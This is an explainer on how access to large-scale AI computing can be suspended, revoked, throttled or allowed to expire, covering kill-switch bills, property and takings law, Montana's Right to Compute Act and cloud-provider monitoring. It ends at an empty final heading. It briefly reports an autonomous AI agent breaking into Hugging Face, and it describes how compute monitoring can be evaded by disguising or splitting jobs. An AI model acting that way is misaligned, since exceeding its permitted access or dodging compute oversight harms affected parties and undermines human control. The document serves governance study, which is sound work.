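# Reversible compute rights: how society could revoke or suspend access to large-scale AI computation

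## Computing power for AI and the ways access to it can be withdrawn

Reversible compute rights are permissions to use large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) which the grantor can withdraw and later restore. The grantor might be a company that rents out chips, a government, or several governments acting under a treaty. The name covers a family of proposals, and their supporters use other names for them: kill switches, off-switches, pause buttons, licences. (None of this has to do with "reversible computing", the design of programs that run backward as easily as forward and so, in theory, save energy, which is the subject of Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).)

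In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, two members of the US House introduced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the means to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By then, AI had become an election issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and counts over 40 successful ballot measures to restrict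 data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A program runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. Both are computations made up of enormous numbers of simple arithmetic steps, usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations.

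Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run depends mainly on the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the program goes over that data. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed, according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. A House bill of September 2026 would generally count a system as "advanced" at 10²⁵ operations or more, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

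Inference needs relatively little computing power for each copy of a trained model, though a developer with many customers runs many copies at once. Inference and training also look different from outside the building. Heim and colleagues point out that a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster in training typically reads data stored on site. Withdrawing computing power from a training run delays a model that nobody uses yet, while withdrawing it from inference takes away a service that people may depend on. The model's weights remain in either case, and anyone who has a copy of the file can run the model on other suitable hardware.

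AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI uses. The largest designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Their chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them all into "H100 equivalents", named after the Nvidia model that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100 equivalents. The conversion uses rated peak speeds, so it is a rough guide to actual performance.

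A frontier data centre holds hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents. The largest in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the capacity of its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other overheads would add roughly a fifth to the hardware figure. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

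### Who can stop a computation

If someone asks Claude to write a piece of software and the request goes to New Carlisle, several parties could prevent Claude from answering.

Anthropic, as the developer, has the most precise control. A developer can refuse new requests, close or restrict accounts, cut the computing power behind a model, disable one capability, or shut the whole model down. The House bill would require developers to maintain these abilities, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. But developers usually do not own the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

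The cloud provider, in this case Amazon, can lock the developer out of the rented machines, which stops every model and training run on them at once. Its control is cruder because it doesn't know what the machines are computing. Heim and colleagues note that data-centre operators can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type, when, and with how much internet traffic, but little else.

The company that runs the building can also cut off access. This is often the cloud provider, but the operator of a facility and the owner of its hardware can be separate firms. Whoever physically possesses a chip can exclude everyone else from it. Sastry and colleagues observe that the crudest way is to unplug the network or the power, though operators normally control access through software. Unplugging a hall also stops whatever other customers run there. The electricity supplier can only cut off the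 whole site, so it cannot spare a hospital's records system that shares the building with a suspect training run.

Of the parties that can withdraw access, the chip maker is the furthest removed from the running computation. Nvidia, or the factory that makes chips to its designs, can refuse to deliver the next order, but ordinary chips that have already shipped keep working without the maker's approval. Proposals for chips that need a renewable licence aim to change that.

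Real chains are more complicated than this one. Epoch AI's table of owners and users lists CoreWeave as the owner of the hardware at a site called Helios and Microsoft as its user. Microsoft in turn rents some of the capacity it gets from such companies to its own customers. Outside investors may own a share of a data centre or hold its chips as collateral for a loan. An order to "suspend the developer's computing power" therefore has to name the party that must act. The chain can also be very short. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site, so an authority that wanted to stop the chips there would have to go to Meta itself or to whoever supplies the electricity.

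### Why computing power, and not something else

Modern proposals of this kind lean heavily on an argument that Sastry and colleagues set out in 2024. AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, and a government that wants a hold on the process has to choose which of them to reach for. They pick computing power because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply is concentrated. (Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Heim and colleagues, in their summary of the work, call the resulting suspicion of bias "healthy".)

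Withdrawing access depends above all on excludability. A chip is a physical object with finite capacity, so two customers cannot use the same capacity at once, and whoever possesses the chip decides who can use it. An algorithm has no such limit, and once it is published, nobody can control who uses it, because anyone can easily copy it and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

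Most large AI data centres are easy to find on satellite images because they cover up to several football fields and need heavy cooling and power equipment. An owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when the paper appeared. A more important limit on detectability is that finding the building does not reveal which models run inside it. Learning that requires the operator's cooperation and raises privacy problems. Computing power is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while the talent of a research team is far harder to measure. But the chip count only shows how much the owner could compute, not what it did compute.

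The fourth property, concentrated supply, can change with the market. The 2024 paper reported that TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sold, and that Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Some of this may no longer hold in 2026.

Chip manufacturing is still concentrated in a few companies. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter, while Samsung took 5.9%. Their combined 78.4% is higher than the 74.3% that Sastry and colleagues cited. These shares cover all contract-made chips, including those for phones, so they measure AI chips only indirectly. But TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), the research behind the report, also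 mentions continued supply constraints in the advanced processes that AI processors need, as one would expect if few factories can run them. The main sign of falling concentration is the growth of China's SMIC, whose sales rose 20% in one quarter, bringing its share to 5.4%.

Ownership of the chips has also become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Use is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half. A few owners could therefore withdraw most of the world's AI computing power, but a measure aimed only at the leading developers would probably leave more than half of it running.

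### Suspension, revocation, expiry and throttling

The four words for withdrawal are easy to confuse, so consider an example. A developer rents 10,000 AI chips from a cloud provider for 90 days to train one model. If the chips are H100s, they have a little over 1% of the computing power Meta's Prometheus had in May 2026, which makes this a serious project but well short of the frontier. Running day and night, they supply 240,000 chip-hours a day, or 21.6 million over the term. On day 30, with a third of the work done, the provider discovers something worrying.

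It could throttle the developer, which means cutting the speed or the amount of computing power without stopping it. Suppose it leaves 4,000 of the 10,000 chips running. If the work slows in proportion, the remaining 14.4 million chip-hours take 150 days instead of 60. That is optimistic, since a job laid out for 10,000 chips may need rearranging to fit on 4,000. The rental still ends on day 90, when the developer has completed 60% of its planned training. A long throttle under a fixed term can therefore make a project fail even if nobody formally stops it.

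Suspension is a temporary withdrawal of access, which the same holder may regain. When a provider suspends a developer that is training a model on 10,000 chips, it stops the chips but keeps the account, the contract and the stored files. If the provider lifts the suspension after ten days, the developer resumes training from the last saved copy of the model's weights. The developer loses 2.4 million chip-hours unless the provider extends the contract term.

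Revocation ends a developer's permission to use the chips, and the provider can rent them to someone else. The developer's files may survive, but the developer no longer has a claim to the machines. To resume, it needs a new grant, which the provider may refuse or attach conditions to.

Expiry needs no decision from anyone. If the permission had run for 30 days at a time, it would have lapsed on day 30 unless somebody renewed it. If officials must suspend a computation to stop it, it continues when they are slow, absent or short of information, whereas with expiry it stops until someone renews the permission. Supporters of chip licences like expiry because it is cautious, but it also means that a clerical failure can halt a blameless customer's computation.

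All of these words describe what happens to a permission or to the access it grants, and stopping the machines is a further step. After a regulator revokes a licence, the chips will keep running unless someone who controls the account, the network or the power stops them. The term "kill switch" adds to the confusion because it suggests one final act, whereas the House bill of that name provides for graduated measures that start well short of a shutdown.

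### Two meanings of "reversible"

A compute right can be reversible in the sense that society can withdraw what it granted, or in the sense that the withdrawal can itself be undone. A right can be reversible in the first sense without being reversible in the second, though people who talk about off-switches often have the first in mind and assume the second comes with it. For example, a government that seizes a developer's chips and crushes them has withdrawn the grant but can never restore it. A company that sells chips outright to a distant buyer, with no conditions, has no ready way to withdraw access in the first place, so the question of restoring it doesn't arise.

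Suspension is supposed to be reversible in both senses, but it is only partly so. In the first sense, the provider in the example recovers its chips but not the results of the 30 days of computing the developer has already had. Those results are in the half-trained weights, and if the developer copied them elsewhere, it can continue on any suitable chips it can find. In the second sense, the provider can give the chips back but can't return the ten lost days, during which rivals kept training. If the chips had been serving customers, some of those customers might also have left. To restart, the developer most needs its stored work, because without the weights it would get back chips with no model to run on them. It therefore matters that the House bill would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operational records, as Anadolu Agency reports.

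## Ownership, licences and the claim to use computing power

A developer that loses access to its chips may have lost property, a contractual right to a supplier's service, or only a permission. The immediate effect is the same, but the law treats these losses differently, and so do people deciding whether to pay for the machines.

### What a "right" to use chips consists of

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several relations that have little in common. He named each one separately, and four of the names are useful here.

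A person has a claim when somebody else owes them a duty. A developer that has rented 10,000 chips for 90 days has a claim that the cloud provider keep them running. A person has a liberty (Hohfeld called it a "privilege") to do something when they have no duty not to do it. In a country without AI licensing, anybody who owns enough chips is at liberty to train a model on them, but nobody has a duty to help them. A power is the ability to change someone's legal position. A cloud provider uses a power when it ends a customer's account under the contract. An immunity is protection from such a change. The owner of a data centre has an immunity against a neighbour, because the neighbour cannot cancel the owner's title to it.

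In these terms, a reversible compute right is a liberty to use computing power, but someone else has the power to end that liberty. The holder may run its job but has no immunity against the grantor's decision to stop it.

Most real grants limit the power to revoke, though. If a regulator may revoke a licence only for a safety violation, the holder has an immunity against revocation for any other reason, such as criticising the regulator. Holders under two "revocable" schemes can therefore be in very different positions, depending on how wide the power is and who has it.

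Hohfeld's powers are legal, not physical. A technician who shuts down the hardware without authority stops the computation but leaves the developer's right intact, so the developer can sue.

### Owners, tenants and licence holders

Meta owns the chips at its Prometheus site. It has a claim against everyone else that they not interfere with the chips, a liberty to run whatever the law doesn't forbid, and powers to sell the chips, rent them out or pledge them for a loan. It also has an immunity against losing its title without consent or legal process. To withdraw computing power from Meta, a government has to forbid some use of the chips or take them away. If it bans a use, Meta can still sell the chips or put them to permitted work, but it must still cover the costs of the building, and the chips lose value every month as faster ones come out. Lifting the ban is legally simple because Meta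 still holds title to the chips.

The developer with 10,000 rented chips owns none of the hardware, only a claim to 90 days of machine time. The value of that claim depends on the contract's suspension clause. If the provider suspends the account within the terms, the developer loses access without any breach of contract. If the provider breaks the terms, a court would normally award money, which may arrive long after the training run has failed. The developer can also lose access through an order aimed at somebody else, such as one requiring the owner to shut down the whole data hall.

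A public licence to train large models would give the holder a liberty that unlicensed companies lack, but the holder would still need to buy or rent chips. Revoking the licence would end that liberty and leave the purchase or rental in place, which can be expensive. Suppose the developer in the example needed a licence as well as the rental, and the regulator revoked the licence on day 30. The rental would have 14.4 million chip-hours left. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer would owe $28.8 million for machines it could no longer use for the planned job, unless the contract excused it. A developer that owned its chips could sell them to recover some of the money.

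Large developers often own some chips and rent others. An order against a company's own data centres would not cover the chips it rents, and an order against one cloud provider would not cover chips the company rents from another. A licence applies to the company and its activities, so revoking it would in theory cover the company's training runs wherever the machines are.

### Valuable permissions that nobody owns

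A government can make a permission valuable, let companies trade it and still refuse to treat it as property. The United States has done this with permits to emit air pollution.

In 1990, Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit, because the gas causes acid rain. A plant needed one allowance for each ton, and companies could buy, sell or save allowances. Under 42 U.S.C. 7651b(f), an allowance is a "limited authorization" to emit and "does not constitute a property right." Congress also kept the federal government's authority to terminate or limit allowances. A later Congress could therefore tighten the cap without having to buy the allowances back.

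Utilities invested anyway. Some installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from flue gas, and many switched to low-sulphur coal. By the end of 1999 they had saved more than 11 million unused allowances, which made sense only if they expected the allowances to keep their value. The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013), report that power plants cut their emissions by 36% between 1990 and 2004 while coal-fired generation grew by 25%.

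The saved allowances later lost nearly all their value. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that would have required many eastern plants to hand in two or more allowances for each ton. A federal appeals court rejected the rule in 2008, partly because Congress had never given the agency the power to cancel allowances in this way. The EPA completed a replacement rule in 2011 that created new allowances, and the old ones could not be used to meet the new limits. An allowance that had cost over $1,200 at the end of 2005 sold for less than a dollar in 2012, and the government paid the holders nothing.

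Nobody had revoked the allowances, but a second rule made them worthless. A company with a supposedly secure compute licence could suffer the same loss if a regulator left the licence in place but added a requirement that the licence didn't satisfy. The investment record is also less encouraging than it looks. The utilities had to comply with the cap whether or not they trusted the allowances, and many could pass the cost on to their customers, whereas an AI company can build elsewhere or build less.

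Radio licences are a closer model because they let the holder use something for a fixed term. Under 47 U.S.C. 301, licence holders get "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", and no rights beyond the licence's terms, conditions and period. Another section requires applicants to give up any claim to a frequency that would limit the government's power to regulate it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can revoke a licence for reasons including false statements and wilful violations, but it must first let the holder respond.

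Companies have nonetheless bid about $81 billion in a single auction, which ended in early 2021, for 15-year licences to frequencies suited to 5G phones. They could do so because holders can normally count on renewal. For broadcasters, Congress made this a legal requirement in 1996. The FCC must renew a station's licence if the station has served the public and has no serious violations, and it cannot first compare the station with a rival applicant. Licences are therefore more secure in practice than their wording suggests. A compute licence with the same wording, but with real doubt over every renewal, would be a much riskier purchase.

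To free the frequencies for that auction, the FCC had to move satellite operators out of them. It changed the operators' authorisations and made the winning bidders pay the moving costs, plus up to $9.7 billion if the operators left early. The FCC chose to require these payments because it wanted the operators to leave quickly. A government that withdrew computing power could likewise choose to compensate the holder, even where no court would order it to.

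A permission can become the subject of a property dispute even if it isn't called property. NextWave, a wireless company, bid $4.7 billion for licences in 1996, failed to pay in full and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned them to others. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law had barred the cancellation, because the government may not revoke a bankrupt company's licence simply for an unpaid debt of this kind. That rule would probably still let a regulator revoke a bankrupt AI company's licence for safety reasons, but it might block a revocation over unpaid fees.

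### When the US government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and the same rule binds the states. Courts treat taking possession very differently from restricting use, and the government nearly always has to pay when it takes possession. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking, and held that movable goods get the same protection as land. That protection would cover chips, which are also movable goods.

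When the government only restricts how property is used, an owner who claims compensation usually loses. The leading case is *Penn Central* (1978), in which the Court refused compensation to the owners of Grand Central Terminal after New York City stopped them from building an office tower on top of it. Courts have since weighed the owner's financial loss, how far the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the kind of government action involved. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the owner is owed compensation without this weighing if a regulation removes all economic use of land, unless older rules, such as the law of nuisance, already forbade the use.

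Two wartime cases closely resemble the problem of idle computers. In 1942 a federal board ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers would move to more urgent mining. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never occupied or used the mines. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike and ran them for several months. The Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that the government had to pay.

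Suppose the government orders the owner of the 10,000 chips to switch them off for a month while officials investigate. This resembles the closure of the gold mines. The owner keeps the hardware and, if the chips have a working life of five years, loses a sixtieth of it. The Court also held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that moratoriums which stopped landowners from building for 32 months did not automatically count as a taking. Compensation for a one-month suspension is therefore unlikely. The answer would probably change if officials used the month to run their own work on the chips, because that would be like taking over a mine instead of closing it.

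A developer that rents computing power seems even less likely to be compensated. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire production for the year, and Omnia, a customer, lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A developer whose provider shut down under a government order would face the same argument, even if the developer's contract was worth more than the month's rent.

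It is harder to predict whether a permanent ban would require compensation. If the government banned only training runs above some number of operations, the owner could still use the chips to serve customers or run smaller jobs, and would have to claim a partial loss under the *Penn Central* factors. A ban on every use of AI chips would leave the owner with little but scrap. But the automatic rule in *Lucas* concerns land, and the Court added there that owners of other property should be aware that new regulation might even make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. Owners can run chips as well as sell them, so the remark doesn't settle the matter. *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) favours the government. The state banned the brewing of beer, a brewery lost most of its value, and the Court required no compensation.

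If the government instead took the banned chips for its own use, the raisin case would apply, and the government would probably have to pay their market value. A government that wants to avoid paying will therefore prefer to leave the idle chips with their owner, even though the owner might turn them back on.

Compensation is least likely for a chip that carries a licence requirement from the day of its sale. The buyer was never free to run it without a licence, so the government takes nothing the buyer owned when the licence lapses. Timing mattered in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), where Monsanto had given the EPA secret data in order to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after Congress had made clear that the agency could use or disclose it. But the Court held that disclosing data from earlier years, when the law had promised confidentiality,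 could be a taking. By the same reasoning, an owner who bought chips free of conditions has a better claim against a new licence requirement than someone who buys them later with the requirement attached.

There are limits to this. The Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that buying land after a restriction took effect does not by itself defeat a claim, and in the raisin case it refused to treat the ordinary sale of goods as a favour for which the government could demand a share of them. Congress therefore can't be sure of escaping every future claim by announcing its conditions early. (If the chip maker imposes the licence by contract, with no government involved, the Fifth Amendment doesn't apply at all.)

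States can protect owners more than the Constitution requires. Arizona's Proposition 207, which voters approved in 2006, requires state and local governments to compensate owners when a new land-use law lowers the value of their property, unless the law protects public health. KJZZ's *Court* (2026) describes a Proposition 207 claim against Phoenix for more than $54 million. A developer bought industrial land in 2021 and spent millions preparing it for a data centre. In 2025 the city began to require special permits, which the developer says would force it to buy costly cooling and soundproofing. A judge threw out a separate claim for compensation under the ordinance itself but kept the Proposition 207 claim alive. At a hearing set for 17 November, the city would have to prove that its ordinance was necessary to protect public health. Proposition 207 is about land, so an order to shut down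 chips would probably fall outside it, but a rule about where chips may run could fall within it.

### The case for a right to compute

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the government may decide who can use large amounts of computing power. Some people reject that assumption. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argues in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* that lawful access to computing comes from rights people already have and is not a privilege for a government to grant.

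Three arguments support this view. First, people use computers to write, do research and publish, so control over computers is partly control over expression. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this point in *Minneapolis Star* (1983), when it struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Second, a revocable permission gives the grantor influence even if it is never revoked. A newspaper that needed a new licence for its presses every month would hesitate to attack the licensing office, even if the office had never refused anyone. Third, most of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud, are already illegal, so the state can punish those who commit them and leave everyone else's machines alone. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* makes this third argument, saying that officials should go after illegal conduct and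 not the technological tool.

The argument is strongest for ordinary computers and small firms. It is weaker for the few companies that can train a frontier model, since requiring a licence for runs above 10²⁵ operations would affect almost no newspapers or laboratories. Relying on punishment after the fact also assumes that there is a culprit who could have been deterred. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was far from obvious who that culprit would be.

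Montana was the first state to write a right to compute into law. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard closely follows strict scrutiny, the hardest test that US courts apply to a law, which they usually reserve for matters such as race and the content of speech. In Hohfeld's terms, the Act gives computer users an immunity, with exceptions, but it doesn't give anyone a claim to receive chips.

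According to Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), "computational resources" include hardware, software, algorithms, sensors and networks, so the immunity covers a pocket calculator as well as a hall full of AI chips. The Act protects use by an "owner or invitees" but doesn't define invitees, so a court would have to decide whether a cloud customer is one. Because the Act restrains only state and local government, a cloud provider can suspend a customer in Montana as freely as before. The Act also expressly leaves federal law unaffected, so Congress could still pass the kill-switch bill.

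The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order" in protecting the public that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Its examples are fraud and deception, harmful deepfakes, nuisances from data-centre buildings, and risk policies for AI in critical infrastructure. Dangerous behaviour by an AI model is not among them, but the list is open-ended, and the legislators noted in the preamble that some industry leaders see high risks to public health and safety in powerful computing.

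A state order that suspended one developer for a month, on specific evidence of danger, would have a fair chance of passing this test. A state scheme in which every large user's permission expired each month would be harder to defend, because it would require users to justify themselves when the Act places the burden of justification on the government. The state would have to show why it couldn't wait for evidence of danger before suspending a user. Cutting the power to a whole building to stop one tenant would be harder still to defend as narrowly tailored.

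An earlier draft of the Montana Legislature's bill required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it. Legislators replaced that requirement with a duty to write a risk management policy, now in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). The operator writes the policy after deploying the system and has to consider a recognised standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan that the operator has already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The enacted text contains neither a shutdown mechanism nor an annual review, although the Mackinac Center still credits the law with both. The draft had also accepted only interests "in public health or safety" as justification for a restriction. Legislators dropped those words, which left the government more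 room to justify restrictions.

The first disputes under the Act have been about buildings. In October 2026 the city of Missoula largely banned data centres, and CubCloud AI, a local firm, sued on 4 November. The firm has 18 employees and an 850-square-foot data centre (Yellowstone Public Radio, *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana*, 2026). It argues that the ban serves no compelling interest and isn't narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*, 2026). Its existing data centre complies with the rules (KPAX, *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*), so the dispute is over its plans to expand.

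CubCloud's chief executive, Joshua Rhines, agrees that the city should regulate large data centres strictly. In MTPR's *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (2026), he compares treating his firm like one of them to putting a local grocery in the same category as Walmart. The city replies that the Act doesn't let data-centre companies "locate wherever they please". If CubCloud won on the ground that it is too small to be treated like a large data centre, the ruling would have little bearing on a rule aimed only at very large users. It might even help defenders of such a rule, since a high threshold is one way to tailor a rule narrowly.

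The Act had made some officials cautious even before a court interpreted it. The chair of the Yellowstone County Commission, facing a proposal for a 5,000-acre data-centre site, says "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). The county's lawyers also doubted a proposed public vote on data centres because of a state Supreme Court decision about wind farms, according to Drew's *Montana counties take different approaches to data center regulation*. But in the same week of July 2026, Missoula County halted data-centre construction for a year.

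Developers have also won without relying on a right to compute. When Hill County, Texas, banned new data centres for a year, a developer sued, arguing that the county lacked the authority to do so, and the county withdrew the ban a week later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. Like Missoula's ordinance, the Texas ban stopped future construction. No court has yet applied Montana's test to an order to switch off computers already in use.

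According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, the Montana bill originated at the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank whose board includes the bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov. The institute is also helping CubCloud with its lawsuit. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, then published a version that the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls essentially identical to Montana's.

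Other legislatures considered the idea, but Montana appears to have been the only state with such a law in late 2026. New Hampshire's House passed a bill in March after a 15–0 committee vote in favour, but the Senate sent it to further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). The House had already killed a constitutional amendment on the subject in January, on a 17–0 committee recommendation. Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in the spring after four hearings, and State Policy Network's *Right to compute explained* lists a South Carolina bill as introduced. A similar measure failed in committee in Idaho, according to Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US*.

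## Suspension by cloud providers and AI developers

Montana's Act leaves cloud providers free to suspend their customers, which they already do under ordinary contracts. This form of withdrawal needs no new chips, laws or treaties. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should build on this practice, and describe four roles for a provider. As a securer, it protects a developer's weights and data from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who rented what and for how long, so that investigators can trace a system after an incident. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their jobs match what they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts the access of customers who break the rules. Banks already do much the same when they verify identities, keep records and block illicit transfers.

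Providers are much readier for some of these roles than for others. Their security is good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group, and suspending an account does not affect a stolen copy of the weights. Keeping records is easy because providers need them for billing, and closing an account is also easy. But Heim and colleagues judge that a provider cannot yet cut off one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider might therefore have to stop everything a developer runs if one of the developer's models began to copy itself like a computer worm.

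### From the customer's name to the closed account

The provider first has to know who the customer is. It already collects names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses customers connect from, though customers can fake much of this. Few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider could feasibly investigate each of them closely. Banks do this with risky clients, sometimes by commissioning a report on who ultimately owns the company.

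Next, the provider has to work out what kind of job the customer is running, and it can do much of this without reading any customer data. Billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long, and are hard for the customer to falsify. The provider's maintenance systems record power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some providers also record how busy each chip and its memory are. In 2024, a frontier training run typically used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of communication between them. Internet traffic also helps distinguish training from inference, because inference needs a steady flow of it and training mostly doesn't.

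Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider could use these signals for routine checks. The provider would list the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be only a few. It would run known jobs on them, record the signals, and use the records to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types. Customers who rent one of these set-ups would declare what they are doing. The classifier would compare the declaration with the signals, and staff would review doubtful cases.

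It is unclear how reliably cloud providers could tell training from inference. The best-known test involved a different task. Using records of more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT, classifiers identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. Researchers in this field have also mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

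Even a classifier with 95% accuracy could flag too many innocent customers for a provider to close accounts on its results alone. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers with large jobs, ten of them are secretly training a frontier model, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of each group. It would catch nine or ten of the ten, but it would also flag about 50 innocent customers. The provider would therefore do better to question flagged customers before deciding whether to close their accounts.

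A provider can establish the size of a job more easily than its type. A single H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a developer with 10,000 of them can do at most about 10¹⁹. At that speed, it would need nearly 12 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the September House bill's threshold for an "advanced" system. Until then, the provider knows that the developer is below the threshold, whatever the job is. Real training runs are slower. At 40% of peak speed, the developer would reach the threshold on about day 29, and only if it had used all the chips to train one model. From day 12 onward, the provider therefore cannot determine from the number of chips and the elapsed time alone whether the developer has reached the threshold.

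Customers can make all of this harder by disguising their work or dividing it among several providers, none of which sees the total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates job recognition as usable today with cooperative customers, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Dividing work is easy for inference, because copies of a model can run independently. It is harder for a single large training run, which has usually needed its chips close together, though methods for training across distant sites are improving.

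Finally, the provider decides whether to throttle the customer, suspend it, or close the account. It can also refuse to start the job until the customer shows it has any legally required approval, which avoids interrupting the job later.

### What the contracts allow

A provider's right to suspend a customer comes mainly from their contract. The standard terms that Amazon, Google and Microsoft published in 2025 gave all three wide powers, but required different amounts of warning.

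Amazon could suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it determined that the customer's use posed a security risk, could expose Amazon or others to liability, or broke the agreement. The customer still owed any charges incurred during the suspension. Amazon could also end the contract immediately on the same grounds, or for any reason with 30 days' notice. After an ordinary termination, Amazon kept the customer's data in place for 30 days, and a customer with no unpaid bills could retrieve it. Amazon did not promise this to customers it terminated for cause.

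Google gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy before suspending them. It could suspend them immediately if their use might harm its network or other customers, or if the law required it. Google also promised to lift an immediate suspension once the problem was resolved, and to explain its reasons on request unless the law forbade it. When a contract ended, Google allowed a recovery period of up to 30 days and then had to delete the data within 180 days.

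Microsoft promised to give notice before a suspension, except where it reasonably believed it had to act immediately, and to suspend only the minimum necessary part of the service. But if the customer hadn't fixed the problem within 60 days, Microsoft could cancel the subscription and delete the data with no retention period. A long dispute could therefore turn a suspension into a revocation, and the customer could lose its model weights as well.

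Providers wrote these clauses mainly with hackers, spammers and unpaid bills in mind. The clauses on security risk and liability are probably broad enough to cover a dangerous training run, although the provider would decide what counts as dangerous. Suppose the developer with 10,000 chips is on terms like Amazon's and pays for reserved chips whether or not it uses them. At $2 per chip-hour, a ten-day suspension would cost it $4.8 million in rent for idle chips. A frontier developer would usually negotiate better terms, and such contracts are rarely public.

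### Parler and Unit 8200

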